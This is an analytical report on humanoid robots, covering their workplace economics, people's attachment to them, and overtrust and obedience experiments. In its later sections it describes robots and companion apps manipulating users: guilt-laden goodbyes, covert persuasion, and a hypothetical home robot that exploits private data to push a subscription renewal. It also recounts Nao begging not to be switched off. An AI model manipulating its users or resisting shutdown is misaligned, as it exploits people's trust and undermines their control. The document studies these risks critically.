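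Another company, Aitu, has sewing robots that separate pieces of fabric with 97% success and could pay for themselves in an estimated 18 months. This job is more interesting than moving boxes because conventional robots handle floppy materials like cloth badly. But the robots fail about once in 33 attempts, so somebody has to stay nearby.

Michael Tam, UBTech's chief brand officer, told the Financial Times in early 2026 that the company's Walker S2 was 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and checking quality. Makers seldom understate their robots' performance, so the true figure is unlikely to be much higher. Tam's range is also consistent with JPMorgan's estimate that it takes about two humanoids to match one worker.

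### The machines that already do these jobs

A fixed arm, or mobile robots with powered rollers, could do the tote transfer at Flowery Branch, because the transfer point stays in one place and Digit works inside a safeguarded cell anyway. Digit's human shape lets it reach totes on GXO's existing mobile robots and put them on the existing conveyor, so nobody had to rebuild either one.

That has some value in a trial, but less each year the job continues. In the earlier comparison between a Digit on subscription and a $250,000 fixed cell, the cell became cheaper after about 2.6 years. Digit has now been at Flowery Branch under contract for about 2.5 years. Its legs have contributed very little, because it works in a small area on a flat floor.

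The conventional way to move BMW's spoilers is with an arm at each line and a cart between them. Aeon replaces these three machines with one, which is a saving if the spoilers move only occasionally. But Aeon rolls on wheels, so the job supports the case for two arms on a mobile base, and a mobile manipulator might do it equally well. General Motors' product chief, Sterling Anderson, similarly says that hands are useful in factories, but "it's not clear that legs are". GM is trying robots with arms and hands that don't walk.

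Filling trolleys with mixed parts is a better job for a humanoid. Roland Berger lists it among the tasks that stay manual even in highly automated plants, and Figure's robot has no cheap machine to compete with. Ben Armstrong, who directs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, thinks humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem" for much repetitive factory work. That is fair for loading a fixture or a conveyor but less so for filling trolleys, though what the job demands is hands that can cope with many different parts. Kelleher also puts hands first in *GXO CEO* (Brady, 2026), describing a hand that can spread its fingers as one of the year's great innovations and showing little interest in robots that run or jump.

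Amazon has already rebuilt its warehouses around machines, so humanoids can add little there. TMTPost concludes that humanoids are worth most at sites still designed for people, and advises makers to avoid work that is already automated. Digit has built its record on handling totes, which is close to that kind of work.

### Early sites as training grounds

Supporters reply that these robots should not be judged by their output. Kelleher calls GXO's warehouses a "living lab". Agility uses data from working Digits to choose and develop new skills, and its co-founder Jonathan Hurst expects this to lead to picking single items and assembling kits. Hexagon gathers training data while Aeon works, and Schaeffler has a "robot gym" where robots practise before they go to the factory floor. On this view, three slow robots in Georgia are a research expense, and the revenue will come when one robot can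 do several jobs and so stay busy all day.

The argument is reasonable, and the history of machine learning gives it some support. But it can also be used to excuse any poor result, because people can always say the robot is still learning. Digit has been moving totes for GXO since 2023, and after three years that is the only job for which anyone has published a running total.

To break even against a worker who costs $30 an hour, a Digit 5 on subscription has to do about 3,600 hours' worth of that worker's labour a year, or about 160,000 totes at 45 an hour. Three robots at Flowery Branch would have averaged about 24,000 each, so output per robot has to rise nearly sevenfold, through faster work, longer hours or both. If GXO reported that output from the new sites at Statesville or Lebanon, along with a falling rate of human help, the early sites would have achieved what supporters claim.

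A second job would be even better evidence. If the same robots moved totes in the morning and built kits in the afternoon, and the second job took weeks to add when the first had taken years, then data from the first job would be helping the robots learn the second. Agility's big contract will provide some of this evidence, since the customer gets more robots only as Digit masters more uses. Kelleher's forecast ends in August 2028, and if GXO still has no humanoids in production by then, the training-ground argument will be much harder to believe.

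## Whether a human shape makes people attach to a machine

Customers such as GXO judge a humanoid by its output, but the people who work or live beside one may also grow fond of it. Psychologists call this bond attachment when it is strong enough that losing the robot, or seeing it damaged or switched off, causes distress. Philosophers disagree about whether such bonds do any harm. Anyone choosing between a humanoid and a purpose-built machine also needs to know how far the human shape causes them, because if people bond just as easily with a vacuum cleaner, buying the plainer robot won't prevent attachment.

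### The dispute over one-sided bonds

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow made an early case against robot companions in *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002). He argued that an owner gets real comfort from a robot pet only by believing, on some level, that the pet cares. Since it doesn't, he wrote, the comfort rests on a delusion, and makers who encourage that delusion are doing wrong. In 2006 Robert and Linda Sparrow added that robots in old people's homes would probably replace some of the little human contact residents still have.

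Sherry Turkle of MIT spent years watching children and old people with robot toys and robot pets. In *Alone Together* (2011), she worries that people who get used to a companion that asks nothing of them will lose patience with the demands of friends. The roboticist Matthias Scheutz warned in a 2012 book chapter that people form one-sided bonds even with robots not designed to be social, and that companies could exploit those bonds.

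Kate Darling, also of MIT, replies in *The New Breed* (2021) that animals are a better comparison than people. Humans have lived with working animals and pets for thousands of years without giving up relationships with other people. John Danaher goes further in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019) and argues that a robot that behaved like a friend consistently enough would give people the same grounds for calling it one as a human friend does. Nobody can inspect a friend's inner life, so people judge friendship by how the friend behaves over time.

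The comparison with pets answers the fear of displacement better than the charge of deception, because a dog does feel something for its owner. The weak point in Danaher's argument is that a person's kindness is good evidence of feeling partly because that person is built like the rest of us, while a company can train a robot to say kind things to increase sales. But Sparrow's argument works only if users are actually fooled. People cry at films without believing them, and many owners talk about their robots in the same half-serious way.

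Whether robots displace human company can be tested, and one small trial favours Darling. Hayley Robinson and colleagues (2013) followed 40 residents of a New Zealand retirement home for 12 weeks. Those who spent time with Paro, a robot shaped like a baby seal, became less lonely than those who did not, and more residents joined in conversations about the robot than about the home's dog. However, residents had Paro in addition to their usual human company, so the trial did not test the Sparrows' fear, which is about what a home does when it is short of staff and the robot is cheaper.

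In *Who Owns the Robot?* (2025), Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues asked 22 people at three Cambridge events about robots that coach users on their wellbeing. One participant objected that "affection won't be returned". Another thought users would want the robot to recognise them and would be disappointed if they had to introduce themselves again. Others worried that a robot might distort how children learn to attach to people. A study this small can show what people fear but not how often it happens. The first two complaints also conflict, since a robot that remembered its users better would invite more of the affection it can't return.

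### Why people see minds in machines

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to something that isn't human. Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo set out the standard theory in *On Seeing Human* (2007), tracing anthropomorphism to three causes.

People know human minds better than any other kind, so a human cue such as a face or a reaching arm brings that knowledge to mind. They also want to predict what things around them will do, and assuming a thing has intentions is a quick way to do so. In one experiment, people saw more human qualities in an unpredictable dog than in a predictable one. Finally, people want company, and lonely people look harder for it.

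A human shape works mainly through the first of these causes. A vacuum cleaner that wanders unpredictably can make people want to explain its behavior, and a talking machine of any shape can appeal to somebody who is lonely. On this theory, shape is almost the only cause that applies to a Digit that moves totes along the same route all day among human colleagues. All three causes would apply to a talking humanoid in the home of someone who lives alone.

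Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, measured how much a human shape adds to people's tendency to attribute a mind to a robot. They showed each of 180 people in Britain a picture of one of three household robots: Toyota's one-armed HSR, the small humanoid Nao, or Nadine, an android made to look like a real woman. Each person then gave the explanation they would expect from the robot for each of ten actions. The share of explanations that implied a mind was 64% for the HSR, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. The correlation between humanlikeness and such explanations was weak, at 0.18.

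The 64% is probably too high, because the researchers counted answers such as "The fridge was empty" as signs that the robot perceives things. But they applied the same rule to all three robots, so the small rise from one to the next is easier to trust. People readily described the robots as knowing and wanting things, but only four of the 1,800 answers mentioned a feeling.

### Face, surface and body

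"Humanlike" covers several features, which Elizabeth Phillips and colleagues at Brown University separated in 2018 with the Anthropomorphic Robot Database (ABOT). According to Communications of the ACM, 98 people rated photographs of 200 robots for humanlikeness, and more than 1,000 others noted which of 18 features each robot had. Hu, Hu and colleagues have since extended the collection to 300 robots. In *RoSIP* (2026), they list the four groups of features: the body (torso, arms and legs), the surface (such as skin and hair), the face (such as eyes and mouth), and wheels or treads.

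| Robot | Appearance | ABOT score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Jibo | Tabletop assistant | 1.4 |
| Toyota HSR | One arm with a gripper | 9.9 |
| Pepper | Humanlike upper body on wheels | 42.2 |
| Nao | Doll-sized, on two legs | 45.9 |
| Geminoid | Android copy of its maker | 92.6 |
| Nadine | Android woman | 97.0 |

Pepper has no legs, yet it scores less than four points below Nao. The two robots differ in other ways, but their scores suggest that putting a humanoid on wheels would not make it look much less human. Small facial details matter more. A robot with a head, face, nose and eyes scores 23.7, and adding eyebrows raises that to 30.1.

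The scores come from still photographs on a white background, which don't show how large a robot is or how it moves. Tony Belpaeme, a roboticist then at the University of Plymouth, told the magazine that meeting a robot leaves a different impression from seeing its picture. This is an important limitation when applying the scores to a robot that is as tall as a person and walks towards you.

Bertram Malle, one of ABOT's creators, argues against using a single scale of human likeness, because body, face and surface each affect what people infer about a robot (Robohub, *What People See in a Robot*, 2018). Researchers at TU Berlin tested this by having 300 people rate 251 ABOT robots. A robot's apparent ability to plan and act depended mostly on its body, particularly in combination with its face, while its apparent ability to feel and sense depended on body, face and surface together.

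The factory humanoids Digit and Atlas have a torso, arms and legs but no humanlike face, according to *Humanoid Robots and Humanoid AI* (2024). They would score high on body and close to zero on face and surface. People will therefore probably see them as able to act but not to feel much, and are more likely to overtrust them than to feel affection for them.

Adding a face to a robot could change how people see it, even if the rest of the robot stays the same. Broadbent, Kumar and colleagues (2013), in *Robots with Display Screens*, had 30 people interact with the same healthcare robot three times, once each with a humanlike face, a silver face and no face on its screen. People thought the robot had more of a mind and a better personality when it showed the humanlike face. They found the silver face the eeriest. Makers can put a screen with a face on almost any robot, including a purpose-built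 one.

### The uncanny valley

Attachment would be less of a worry if people found humanlike robots repulsive. In 1970, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, until the robots are almost human and seem eerie. He thought liking would then drop steeply before recovering for a perfect copy. Mori called the drop the uncanny valley and expected movement to deepen it. He based this idea on his own impressions rather than data.

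Two reviews of later research seem to disagree about the uncanny valley, the drop in liking for machines that look almost human. *A Meta-analysis of the Uncanny Valley's Independent and Dependent Variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2021) found a large effect, of about one standard deviation. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* (Mara, Appel and Gnambs) pooled 49 studies with 3,556 participants and found that liking rose with humanlikeness, then levelled off about three-quarters of the way up the scale, with no drop.

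Diel and colleagues mostly tested different things from Mara's team. Diel's group included computer-generated and deliberately distorted faces, which researchers can make as close to human as they like. Mara's team accepted only real robots, or photos and videos of them, and a third of the ratings were of Nao. Almost none of their robots scored above 3.5 out of 5 for humanlikeness, so the studies included few if any that were humanlike enough to fall where Mori expected the uncanny valley. In 2016, Maya Mathur and David Reichling used photographs of 80 real robot faces and did find a dip among the nearly human ones.

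The uncanny valley probably exists for realistic faces. Kopecka and Such also saw a hint of it, since 14 descriptions of Nadine used words like "eerie", compared with three each for Nao and the HSR. But a robot with a visor for a head is far from the valley, and giving it a simple, friendly face would move it towards the part of the curve where liking is highest. The valley is therefore a reason not to build androids, but it does little to stop people becoming attached to the humanoids that companies are selling.

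Eeriness may not prevent sympathy. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed each of 201 people one of three videos of somebody mistreating a robot. Viewers found a simple two-legged robot eerier than a six-legged "spider", and more spine-tingling than either the spider or a Unitree humanoid. Software analysing their faces through webcams also detected the most anger in those who watched the two-legged robot.

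### What shape does in experiments

Eileen Roesler, Dietrich Manzey and Linda Onnasch (2021) combined 78 studies with about 6,000 participants in *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction*. On average, humanlike features had a medium-sized positive effect on how people perceived and responded to robots. But the pooled results showed no benefit for empathy, perceived safety or task performance. The positive effects were consistent only in social uses, such as companionship.

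Studies of first impressions show a similar pattern. In *Calm beats cute*, people rated four designs for a robot that helps its user to breathe calmly. The two humanoid designs scored 4.0 and 3.9 for warmth, the animal-like one 4.1 and the machine-like one 2.4. The machine-like design trailed the others by a very large 1.3 to 1.5 standard deviations, while the differences between the humanoid and animal-like designs were negligible. In *National Stereotypes and Robots' Perception*, people rated two machine-like robots as much colder than a human-like one, by nearly as wide a margin. These results suggest that machine-like robots seem less warm, but that a robot can seem warm without looking human.

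Those ratings matter less once people have a job to do. In *Feeling with a robot*, about 180 people collaborated with either a humanlike robot or a technical-looking one. They liked the two equally, and in every condition they saw the robot more as a tool than a team member. They also rated the technical-looking robot as more competent, 78 points to 69.

In the videos of mistreatment, self-reported anger averaged 4.1 for the humanoid and 3.0 for the spider, a gap of a little over half a standard deviation. The robots' shapes may not explain the whole gap, because the abuse also differed. Someone broke the spider's legs one by one, kicked the two-legged robot, and shoved and taunted the humanoid. Some people who saw the spider still felt sorry for it and called their own reaction irrational.

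Speech had a stronger effect in the best-known experiment. For *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching...* (2018), Horstmann, Bock and colleagues asked 85 people, nearly all students, to spend about ten minutes with the robot Nao, planning a week and answering questions. A hidden experimenter chose Nao's replies. A voice over the loudspeakers then told the participants they could switch the robot off if they liked. Nao begged about half of them not to and said it was scared.

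Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no plea. Those who switched it off hesitated for an average of 10 seconds after a plea and 4.7 seconds without one. Whether Nao had chatted about itself or stuck to the task made no significant difference to the decision. People hesitated longest, for 14 seconds, when a robot that had stuck to the task suddenly pleaded. Horstmann's team suspects that the emotional outburst clashed with the impression people had already formed of the robot.

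This is good evidence that a sentence or two from a robot can change what people do to it, but it does not show that they were attached to it. Some of the 13 people who left the robot on did so out of curiosity or for fear of doing something wrong, and the other 30 of the 43 switched it off anyway. The experiment also does not show that a human shape matters, because everyone met the same Nao and a talking box might have got the same result.

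### Attachment without a human body

People seem to attach even to purpose-built robots that look nothing like humans. Ja-Young Sung and colleagues found in *My Roomba Is Rambo* (2007) that owners gave names and genders to their Roombas, which are disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaners. Some customers of iRobot, the Roomba's maker, have wanted their own robot repaired rather than replaced.

Soldiers have become attached to robots that don't look human. Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 American bomb-disposal specialists, whose robots typically have tracks and one arm. Some named their robots and felt sad or angry when an explosion destroyed one, though they said this did not affect how they used the robots. In 2007 the Washington Post reported that an army colonel had stopped a test of a mine-clearing robot that looked like a stick insect. The robot had been losing a leg in each explosion, and the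 colonel called the test inhumane.

These cases show that narrow designs don't always prevent attachment, but they are weaker evidence of strong attachment than they first appear. People also name cars and boats, and the soldiers kept sending their robots towards bombs, which few people would do with a dog they loved. Designing a robot for a narrow task, without speech or features that invite affection, seems to keep most bonds mild.

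Movement and a story are enough to start a bond. Darling and two colleagues asked people to take a mallet and hit a Hexbug, a tiny toy that scuttles like an insect. The participants hesitated longer when the toy came with a name and a short history. Horstmann and colleagues describe studies in which people who watched someone torture Pleo, a robot dinosaur, pitied it and became physically agitated.

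Conversation alone can make people attach to a machine that has no body. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that turned users' typed statements into questions. His secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Since then, many users of the companion app Replika have described their chatbot as a friend or partner.

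In the studies pooled by Mara, Appel and Gnambs, people rated robots that talked or made sounds 0.27 points more likeable on a five-point scale than silent ones, but no more humanlike. They rated moving robots 0.35 points more humanlike than still ones, but no more likeable. Differences in humanlikeness explained only about 5% of the variation in how much people liked the robots.

A body still adds something to a conversation. Axelsson and colleagues cite a study in which people told a robot more about themselves during a wellbeing exercise than they told a smart speaker, and their mood improved only with the robot. That comparison can't show whether the body has to be human-shaped, and Paro's success with lonely residents suggests it doesn't.

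Conversation therefore seems to influence attachment the most, and a torso with arms and legs the least. Movement easily provokes sympathy, while a face makes a machine seem more capable of feeling. This ranking is tentative because it compares separate studies that measured different things, mostly over a few minutes. A better experiment would give the same voice and script to a humanoid, a robot animal and a plain box on wheels, and follow their owners for a year.

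In practice these influences often occur together. Makers want people to instruct general-purpose humanoids by talking to them, and Frey and colleagues, including Sparrow, expect humanlike gaits to help robots act as "intuitive companions". But buyers can't avoid the issue just by choosing another shape, since Amazon's new warehouse robot also takes conversational instructions. Whether a robot talks about itself or about its work matters more than its shape.

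### When the robot stops

Sony stopped making its robot dog AIBO in 2006 and stopped repairing it in 2014. Some owners then turned to former Sony engineers, who made repairs with parts from AIBOs that no longer worked. From 2015, a Buddhist temple east of Tokyo held funerals for hundreds of the dogs before the engineers took them apart. The ceremonies were partly practical and partly playful, but many owners were plainly grieving for a robot they had spent years with, even though it had no human features and could hardly talk.

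Moxie was a more worrying case because its users were children. The American company Embodied sold it for about $800 as a companion to help five- to ten-year-olds practise social skills. It had an animated face and a rounded body with small arms and no legs, and it held conversations using AI models on remote servers. In December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing after a funding round failed, and that Moxie would stop working without the servers.

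Embodied gave parents a letter to help them explain the loss of its robot Moxie to their children. Some parents posted videos of children crying as they said goodbye. The company later released software that let technically skilled owners run the robot from a computer at home. The videos are anecdotal, and the most upset families were the most likely to post, but they do show that some children felt a real loss over a robot without a humanlike body.

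Adults can react similarly to a change in software. In February 2023 Replika removed erotic conversation from its app, and many users complained that their companion had become cold or was no longer the same person. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found that users were mourning a loss, although the app was still running.

Losing a robot this way differs from losing a pet, though Darling could reply that pets die too and that children learn from it. A pet doesn't die because its breeder ran out of money, and pets don't all die in the same week. These cases are also a problem for Danaher's account, which requires a robot friend to behave like a friend consistently over time. That consistency depends on a company that can change the robot's character overnight or go bankrupt.

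A child could also lose a home humanoid if its maker went out of business, and many of the start-ups that want to sell such robots are losing money. Under a robots-as-a-service contract, the maker owns the robot and can replace it with a newer model. If a home robot lasted the five years that Agility assumes for Digit 5, a child who met it at four would lose it at nine, even if its maker stayed in business.

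## Whether people trust and obey humanlike robots too readily

People can overestimate a robot because it looks more capable than it is, even if they feel no affection for it. In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics*, Brooks makes this the first lesson of his almost five decades in the field. People infer a robot's abilities from its appearance, he writes, and will not accept a robot that lacks those abilities. The Roomba is a flat disc with a handle. It looks as if it can clean a floor, and nobody expects it to climb stairs or wash windows. iRobot's military Packbot has tracks like a small tank's, which suggest that it can cross rubble, and it did so at Fukushima.

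A humanoid's hands suggest that it can pick up whatever a person can, and its face suggests that it understands what it hears. People usually have both abilities. Almost any adult who can fold a towel would also notice a child reaching for the iron, but a robot that has learned to fold towels may have learned nothing about children or irons. Liu and colleagues add that a humanlike look changes how people give instructions and interpret mistakes. An owner may give a vague order and assume that the robot has understood it.

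Overtrust means relying on a robot more than its actual reliability warrants, and the reliability a task requires depends on the stakes. If success is worth B and failure costs H, it makes sense to rely on the robot only when its chance of success, p, is high enough:

**p > H ÷ (H + B)**

Suppose a robot's job is to carry hot soup past a toddler, and an accident would be 20 times as bad as a successful delivery is good. The robot is then worth using only if it succeeds more than 95% of the time. An owner who guesses 98% from its smooth movements, when the true rate is 90%, will let it carry the soup. Even at 90%, the robot has a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row, which would seem to confirm the owner's guess.

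*The Development of Overtrust* gives a reason to expect more of this with humanlike robots, suggesting that their appearance may trigger habits of trust that people learned with one another. Those habits work partly because a trusted person usually feels obliged not to let the other person down, but a robot feels no such obligation.

### Into the smoke

The best-known experiment on overtrust used a robot that hardly looked human. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), 26 people followed a robot to a room, and for half of them it performed badly on the way. According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a hidden researcher steered the robot, and its mistakes included entering the wrong room and driving in circles.

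The volunteers then completed a survey with the door closed while the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off the alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed the robot instead of leaving through the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs.

The researchers also ran smaller trials, which brought the total to 42 volunteers. In some, an experimenter told people that the robot had broken down. In others, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way, and even then most people did not leave the way they had come in.

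Engadget's *humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) identifies the machine as a customised Pioneer P3-AT, a wheeled research robot. It had red lights, two white "arms" for pointing and a sign on its side reading "Emergency Guide Robot". The robot had no face, hands or legs, but its sign and lights conveyed the promise that Brooks attributes to a robot's appearance.

The volunteers also had some reason to follow the robot. Many may not have known the building well, and they could reasonably assume that a university would not lead them into a fire. The researchers suspect that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure.

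A larger follow-up had much the same result. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm during an experiment with 112 people, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. They report that 95.28% followed. No whole number of people out of 112 gives that percentage, but 101 out of 106 does, so the figure probably excludes a few participants.

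People are warier of robots on a screen than in person. Wagner's *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* describes a virtual evacuation in which a robot either escorted people all the way or pointed them towards a second robot.

| What people had seen | Followed an escorting robot | Followed a pointing robot |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
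| An earlier mistake by the robot | 60% | 19% |
| A crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Both | under 12% | 3% |

People were less likely to follow the escorting robot if it had made a mistake earlier, but seeing other people leave another way had a larger effect. This matters for home robots because someone who lives alone has no one else there to watch.

Wagner, who also worked on the smoke experiment, reports that a robot with two arms gave the clearest directions of the designs his group tested. Arms can therefore make people more likely to follow a robot simply because its directions are easier to understand. Trusting a robot too little can kill people in a fire, as can trusting it too much. Wagner wants evacuation robots to behave with authority because people often ignore fire alarms.

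### Giving orders

People also obey robots outside emergencies, when they have plenty of time to think. In the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014), James Young and Derek Cormier describe an experiment at the University of Manitoba in which they asked people to rename computer files by hand for up to 80 minutes. They told participants three times that they could leave whenever they liked. When someone tried to stop, the experimenter responded with up to four increasingly firm prompts, ending with "The experiment requires that you continue."

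Half of the participants had a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat as their experimenter, and 86% of them stayed to the end. The rest had Nao, the doll-sized humanoid, which spoke in a childlike voice, and 46% of them stayed. The groups may have been very small, since 12 out of 14 people and six out of 13 would give those percentages. Many people argued with the robot or offered it compromises, but kept renaming files.

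Some participants may have been obeying the university rather than the robot. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* reproduces the researchers' summary, which says that people may shift the authority from the robot to a person, and that they may think a robot is malfunctioning when it asks for something odd. Several participants did think Nao might have broken down, but carried on anyway.

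A later study from the same laboratory, *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016), again found that about half of people kept working for a robot after saying they wanted to stop. Changing the robot's body made no detectable difference, nor did telling people that a person was controlling it. The researchers suggest that the robot's apparent authority matters more.

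*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) compares a humanoid robot more directly with a non-humanoid one. Sixty people practised finding military vehicles in blurry radar images, with a coach who urged them to continue each time they tried to move on. The coach was a woman, a humanoid Nao robot, or a Roomba in a plastic shell with a camera on top. Both robots used the same synthetic voice. After first asking to stop, people kept going for an average of 21.5 minutes with the woman, 9.6 with the Nao and 9.8 with the Roomba.

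Only 20 people had each coach, so the experiment could have missed a difference of about four minutes between the robots in either direction. But the disguised Roomba scores less than one on the ABOT scale of human likeness and Nao scores 46, so if a human shape gave a robot much authority, the experiment should have shown some sign of it. The researchers wondered whether both robots were too small and cute to be imposing, so they repeated the test with 91 US Air Force cadets and added Baxter, a two-armed robot about six feet tall from Brooks's old company. Human likeness again had only a weak effect.

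Being taller may even make a robot less persuasive. In *A Matter of Height* (Faber, Grishko and colleagues, 2025), a rolling service table approached 44 students who thought their experiment was over. It carried a tablet inviting them to answer 300 questions as a favour. Students answered an average of 133 questions when the table was 95 centimetres tall and 81 when it was 132 centimetres tall, and the taller table made them more uncomfortable. The difference in the number of answers only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a result from tables may not apply to humanoids.

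Presenting a robot as an authority can also make people less likely to comply. Faber and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat in which people complied more with a robot presented as a peer than with one presented as an authority. People obeyed the Manitoba robots because the robots were running the experiment, but they would probably comply more with a home robot if it were presented as a friend.

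### Children and peer pressure

Children may be more easily led than adults. In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues adapted Solomon Asch's conformity test, in which people say which of three lines matches a fourth. The answer is obvious, but everyone else in the room sometimes gives the same wrong one. They tested 43 children aged seven to nine, with three Nao robots as the rest of the group.

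Children working alone got 87% of the answers right. With the robots present they got 75% right, and about three-quarters of their wrong answers matched the robots'. The team also tested 60 adults, who gave in to a group of people but not to a group of robots.

The result for children is worrying because they could see the lines for themselves and didn't need to trust the robots' expertise. But the experiment had no comparison group of machine-like robots, so it can't show whether the Naos' human shape caused the pressure.

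### Advice about killing

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people believe a robot's advice, which is different from obeying its orders. In a simulated drone mission, people saw a rapid series of images marked as containing enemies or civilians. They then had to recall how one image had been marked and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot gave its opinion before they made a final choice. It said that it could make mistakes, but people did not know that its opinions were random.

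In the first experiment, the 135 participants changed their identification in 58% of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their initial identifications were right 72% of the time, but their accuracy fell to 54% in the cases where the robot disagreed. The robot was RoboThespian, a life-sized humanoid with an expressive face, either in the room or projected on a screen. Its physical presence made no difference to how often people changed their identifications.

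The second experiment, run online with 423 people, compared advisers of different shapes. Participants changed their minds 67.9% of the time when the adviser that disagreed with them was an animated humanoid, 68.9% when it was a motionless machine with a camera that spoke the same words, and 65.1% when it was a machine that gave its verdict as text. Conversation therefore added three or four percentage points, while a humanlike body and face had no measurable effect.

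People were unsure of their own memory, and on average they rated the robots as better at the task than themselves. They had no evidence for this belief, which would otherwise have been a sensible reason to take the robots' advice. The task may also have made people more willing to trust a machine, since many expect computers to be good at recognising images. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that a humanlike body could matter more for social judgements, such as whether a stranger means harm.

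People seem more sceptical of robots' moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in military dilemmas, participants often objected that a computer does not understand right and wrong, and none described following the robot blindly. But Wagner warns that evacuees' accounts of what they did often contradict their recorded movements, so self-reports are weaker evidence than behaviour.

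*Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* helps explain why shape has had so little effect. It found that people trusted a robot more when it seemed competent or warm, and that humanlike design features did not change either relationship. People who saw the robot as more humanlike did respond more strongly to those qualities, so the impression of a mind may be what matters.

### Being in the room

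A humanoid has an advantage over a chatbot because it can stand next to the person it is talking to. Holbrook and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues in which a humanoid robot suggested odd actions, such as throwing books in the trash. People were more likely to comply when the robot was physically present than when they saw it on a screen.

Li (2015), in *The benefit of being physically present*, reviewed 33 experiments of this kind. Robots were more persuasive and made a better impression in the room than on a screen. But when both appeared on a screen, people responded no differently to a real robot than to an animated character. Li concludes that people are influenced by a robot's presence in the room, rather than by its having a physical body.

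Later results are less consistent. Holbrook's team found no effect of presence on trust. In the radar task, people kept going about a third longer for a coach in the room than for one on live video, but that result was borderline. Li's review tallied the direction of effects, not their size, so presence probably helps a robot persuade, though perhaps not by much, and a talking cart in the same room would have the same advantage.

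### How a home robot could manipulate its owner

Manipulation here means steering someone's choices by exploiting feelings or weaknesses, or by hidden means, instead of by giving reasons. A robot that tells its owner a cheaper detergent works just as well is using persuasion. It is manipulating the owner if its software has learned that mentioning loneliness leads people to renew a subscription, and it brings up loneliness on the evening the renewal is due.

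Exploiting an owner's trust in a home robot would take several steps. First, the owner comes to like the robot, or at least enjoys talking to it. Its cameras and microphones then collect facts that a shop or website would rarely have, such as who visits, when the owner drinks, which bills are on the table and what makes the owner cry. A language model uses those facts to tailor a conversation to that person and moment. Finally, someone has to want something from the owner. That could be the maker, an advertiser, a relative with access to the account or a criminal who has broken into it.

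AI can already persuade people without a body. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Slow, hidden influence looks much weaker than open persuasion. In an experiment with 3,160 people, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) had a chatbot covertly argue against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Political opinions may be harder to shift than a lonely person's spending, and eight weeks is short compared with years of living with a robot. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that constant access alone gives a robot great power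 over its owner.

A company that charges a monthly fee for a robot has a reason to discourage people from leaving, much as the makers of companion apps already do. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (Julian De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) examined how popular companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. More than a third of the replies used tactics such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something, and in experiments these tactics kept people chatting for longer.

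A body could strengthen several of these steps. A phone app mostly receives what its user types or shows it, while a robot that moves around the house can capture things the user never chose to share. It can raise a subject when its owner is tired, and it is harder to put away than a phone. It could also fetch the product it recommends. Fetching would take hands, but cameras, wheels and a voice would be enough for the other steps.

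Nobody has shown that people who live with a humanoid robot come to trust it and are then manipulated through that trust. Most of the obedience and advice experiments lasted an hour or so and used robots with scripted lines or a hidden operator. None compared the same persuasive language model in a humanoid, a plain machine and a phone. A year-long trial of attachment could also fill this gap if the researchers recorded what each owner bought, disclosed and agreed to. Until then, it is reasonable to infer from separate findings that robots could manipulate their owners, but the idea that a human shape adds to the danger is mostly a guess.

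### NEO and the vacuum cleaner

The privacy risk is easier to assess because home robots with cameras are already on sale. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid that is 168 centimetres tall and weighs about 30 kilograms. The company priced it at $20,000, or $499 a month, and planned the first deliveries to American homes for 2026.

1X said at the launch that NEO could open doors, fetch things and turn off lights by itself. For a chore it hasn't learned, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee controls the robot remotely and sees through its cameras. The recordings help train the robot. When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried NEO that month, a person controlled it for every chore she saw, and putting three items in a dishwasher took about five minutes.

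| | NEO, as announced in October 2025 | Robot vacuum with a camera |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $20,000, or $499 a month | Usually a few hundred dollars to about $1,500 |
| Work it does alone | Opening doors, fetching things, turning off lights | Mapping and cleaning floors |
| Remote worker | Takes over for chores the robot hasn't learned | Not needed for cleaning |
| Camera's view | Whole rooms, from about head height | Whole rooms, from near the floor |
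| Owner's controls | Approves each session, sets no-go areas, can have people blurred | Sets no-go areas, can buy a model without a camera |

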